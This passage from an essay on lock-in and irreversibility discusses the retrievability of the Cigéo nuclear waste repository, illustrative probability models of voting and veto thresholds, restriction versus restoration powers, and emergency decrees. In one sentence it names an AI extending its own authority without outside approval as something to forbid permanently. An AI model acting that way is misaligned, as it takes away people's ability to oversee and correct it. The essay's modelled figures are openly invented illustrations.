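Keeping the waste easy to retrieve may weaken the containment that makes it safe. Open tunnels need ventilation and repairs, metal parts corrode, and explosive gas can build up. The same scientific panel therefore opposed leaving filled storage tunnels open, according to a French Sénat document. It recommended sealing each tunnel with a watertight barrier, so that it would be safe without upkeep while the packages remained retrievable.

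Nobody has yet shown that retrieval will work under real conditions. The ASNR wants the operator to resolve the problems of corrosion and explosion first, and the Commission nationale d'évaluation wants a trial in a full-length tunnel. A parliamentary inquiry concluded, in an extract republished by Bure en Retz, that reversibility seemed possible only in the first few decades of operation.

People might also abandon the site before sealing it, because of a war, for example. The operator has agreed to study this case. Suppose the chance of abandonment is 0.05% a year, and the chance of discovering a good reason to retrieve the waste starts at 0.2% a year and halves every 30 years as scientists learn more. If an abandoned open site would do as much harm as a sealed one that people needed to reopen, the best time to seal the site is after 60 years, when the two chances are equal.

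The figures are invented, but they illustrate why keeping the repository open for longer isn't always safer. They also support letting a later parliament set the closing date, because it will have a better idea of the real figures. A public debate in 2005 and 2006 ended with the question of whether France should trust geology or society. The national waste agency, Andra, answered that France should trust both.

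### Locking in openness

Parliament can leave the decision to close Cigéo to its successors only if they are still free to make it. Someone might therefore want to protect that freedom permanently, which is the idea behind Ord's suggestion of locking in the minimisation of lock-in. The suggestion seems to contradict itself, because a rule against lock-in that nobody can repeal is itself a lock-in. But if people can repeal the rule, a future majority can do so and then lock in whatever it likes.

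But a ban on one future can leave more futures open than having no ban at all. Suppose a society has ten possible futures, one of which would permanently exclude the other nine. Without a ban, it has a 1% chance of falling into that one each year, and after a century it would have about 4.3 futures open on average. With a ban it would always have nine. The ban is ahead after 12 years. (As with any such count, the numbers depend on how finely someone divides the futures.)

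The rule also doesn't have to be completely fixed. A constitution could require three votes to change it, with an election before each of the last two. A change with a 20% chance of winning each vote, perhaps because of a passing panic, would have a 0.8% chance of passing all three. One with a 90% chance each time would have a 73% chance. Spreading the votes out this way blocks most changes that have only temporary support and lets through most that have lasting support, as long as the votes are reasonably independent.

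This works only if nobody can interfere between votes. A government that won the first vote and then cancelled the elections would decide the other two by itself. So the rules that protect the next vote need stronger safeguards than the policies people vote on.

### Who holds the power to undo

Whoever can undo other people's decisions can abuse that power. A supervisor who can close a region to deliveries can also threaten a town that complains. Shu and Wei's theorem does not rule out such abuse, since a dictator who personally controlled every irreversible decision would satisfy all three boundaries.

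One safeguard is to require several bodies to agree. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10% chance of refusing to act when it should and a 10% chance of acting when it shouldn't. If they make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows:

| Bodies that must agree | Chance the power fails when needed | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
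| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

These figures would be badly wrong if one government appointed all five. It also matters whether the bodies can veto starting a large project, which helps to keep choices open, or ending one, which does the opposite. Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge's view that learning by trial and error needs interest groups that share power, "each having a veto". They also criticise him for not explaining how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them real influence.

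Han and Boyle suggest separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it. The supervisor could immediately impose restrictions approved in advance, and others would review them afterwards. Restarting the system would require new evidence and independent approval. With the five bodies, for example, any two might be able to stop the system, but four would have to agree to restart it.

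This is because stopping usually needs less evidence. Say closing a region does 1 unit of harm a day through lost deliveries, and sending lorries into a dangerous one does 50. The supervisor should close the region if the chance of danger is above 2%, and keep it closed until the chance falls below 2%. But if a hospital there depends on the deliveries, closure might do 40 units of harm a day, and the supervisor should then close the region only if the chance of danger is above 80%. The hospital's patients would want a say in whose risk and whose service count when setting ε and *u*, and Han and Boyle recognise that somebody has to decide this.

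Governments have used emergency restrictions to take power. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the Reichstag, Germany's president signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly until further notice. The decree stayed in force until 1945 because the people who benefited from the restrictions also decided whether to lift them.

South Africa's 1996 constitution makes emergencies harder to prolong. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and later ones need 60%.

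This is the opposite of Han and Boyle's default, but both can be right. A government's restriction on people's rights should end unless someone can justify continuing it, whereas a restriction on a dangerous machine should normally continue until someone can justify ending it. If the machine's restriction expired automatically, the region could reopen before anyone had checked that it was safe.

### Which limits should be permanent

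A permanent ban on an irreversible action is easier to justify when the action would also take away other people's means of objecting to it. Causing human extinction clearly meets this condition, as do abolishing the next election, designing children who can't question their rulers, and letting an AI extend its own authority without outside approval. Irreversibility alone doesn't justify a permanent ban. Sealing the Cigéo nuclear waste repository may become practically irreversible, but the people who sealed it could still vote, move away and change their energy policy.

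Even these limits need interpretation. Someone must decide whether postponing an election during a war amounts to abolishing it, and whether a way of raising children leaves them unable to question anything. Later courts will probably understand such cases better than the people who write the limits, so courts should be able to refine how the limits apply, but no single court or government should be able to remove them.

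A permanent rule also doesn't require a permanent enforcer. Hanson warned that such an enforcer might use its power to lock in its own values. Dividing enforcement among several bodies whose members serve limited terms would be safer, even though those bodies might one day fail to uphold the rule.
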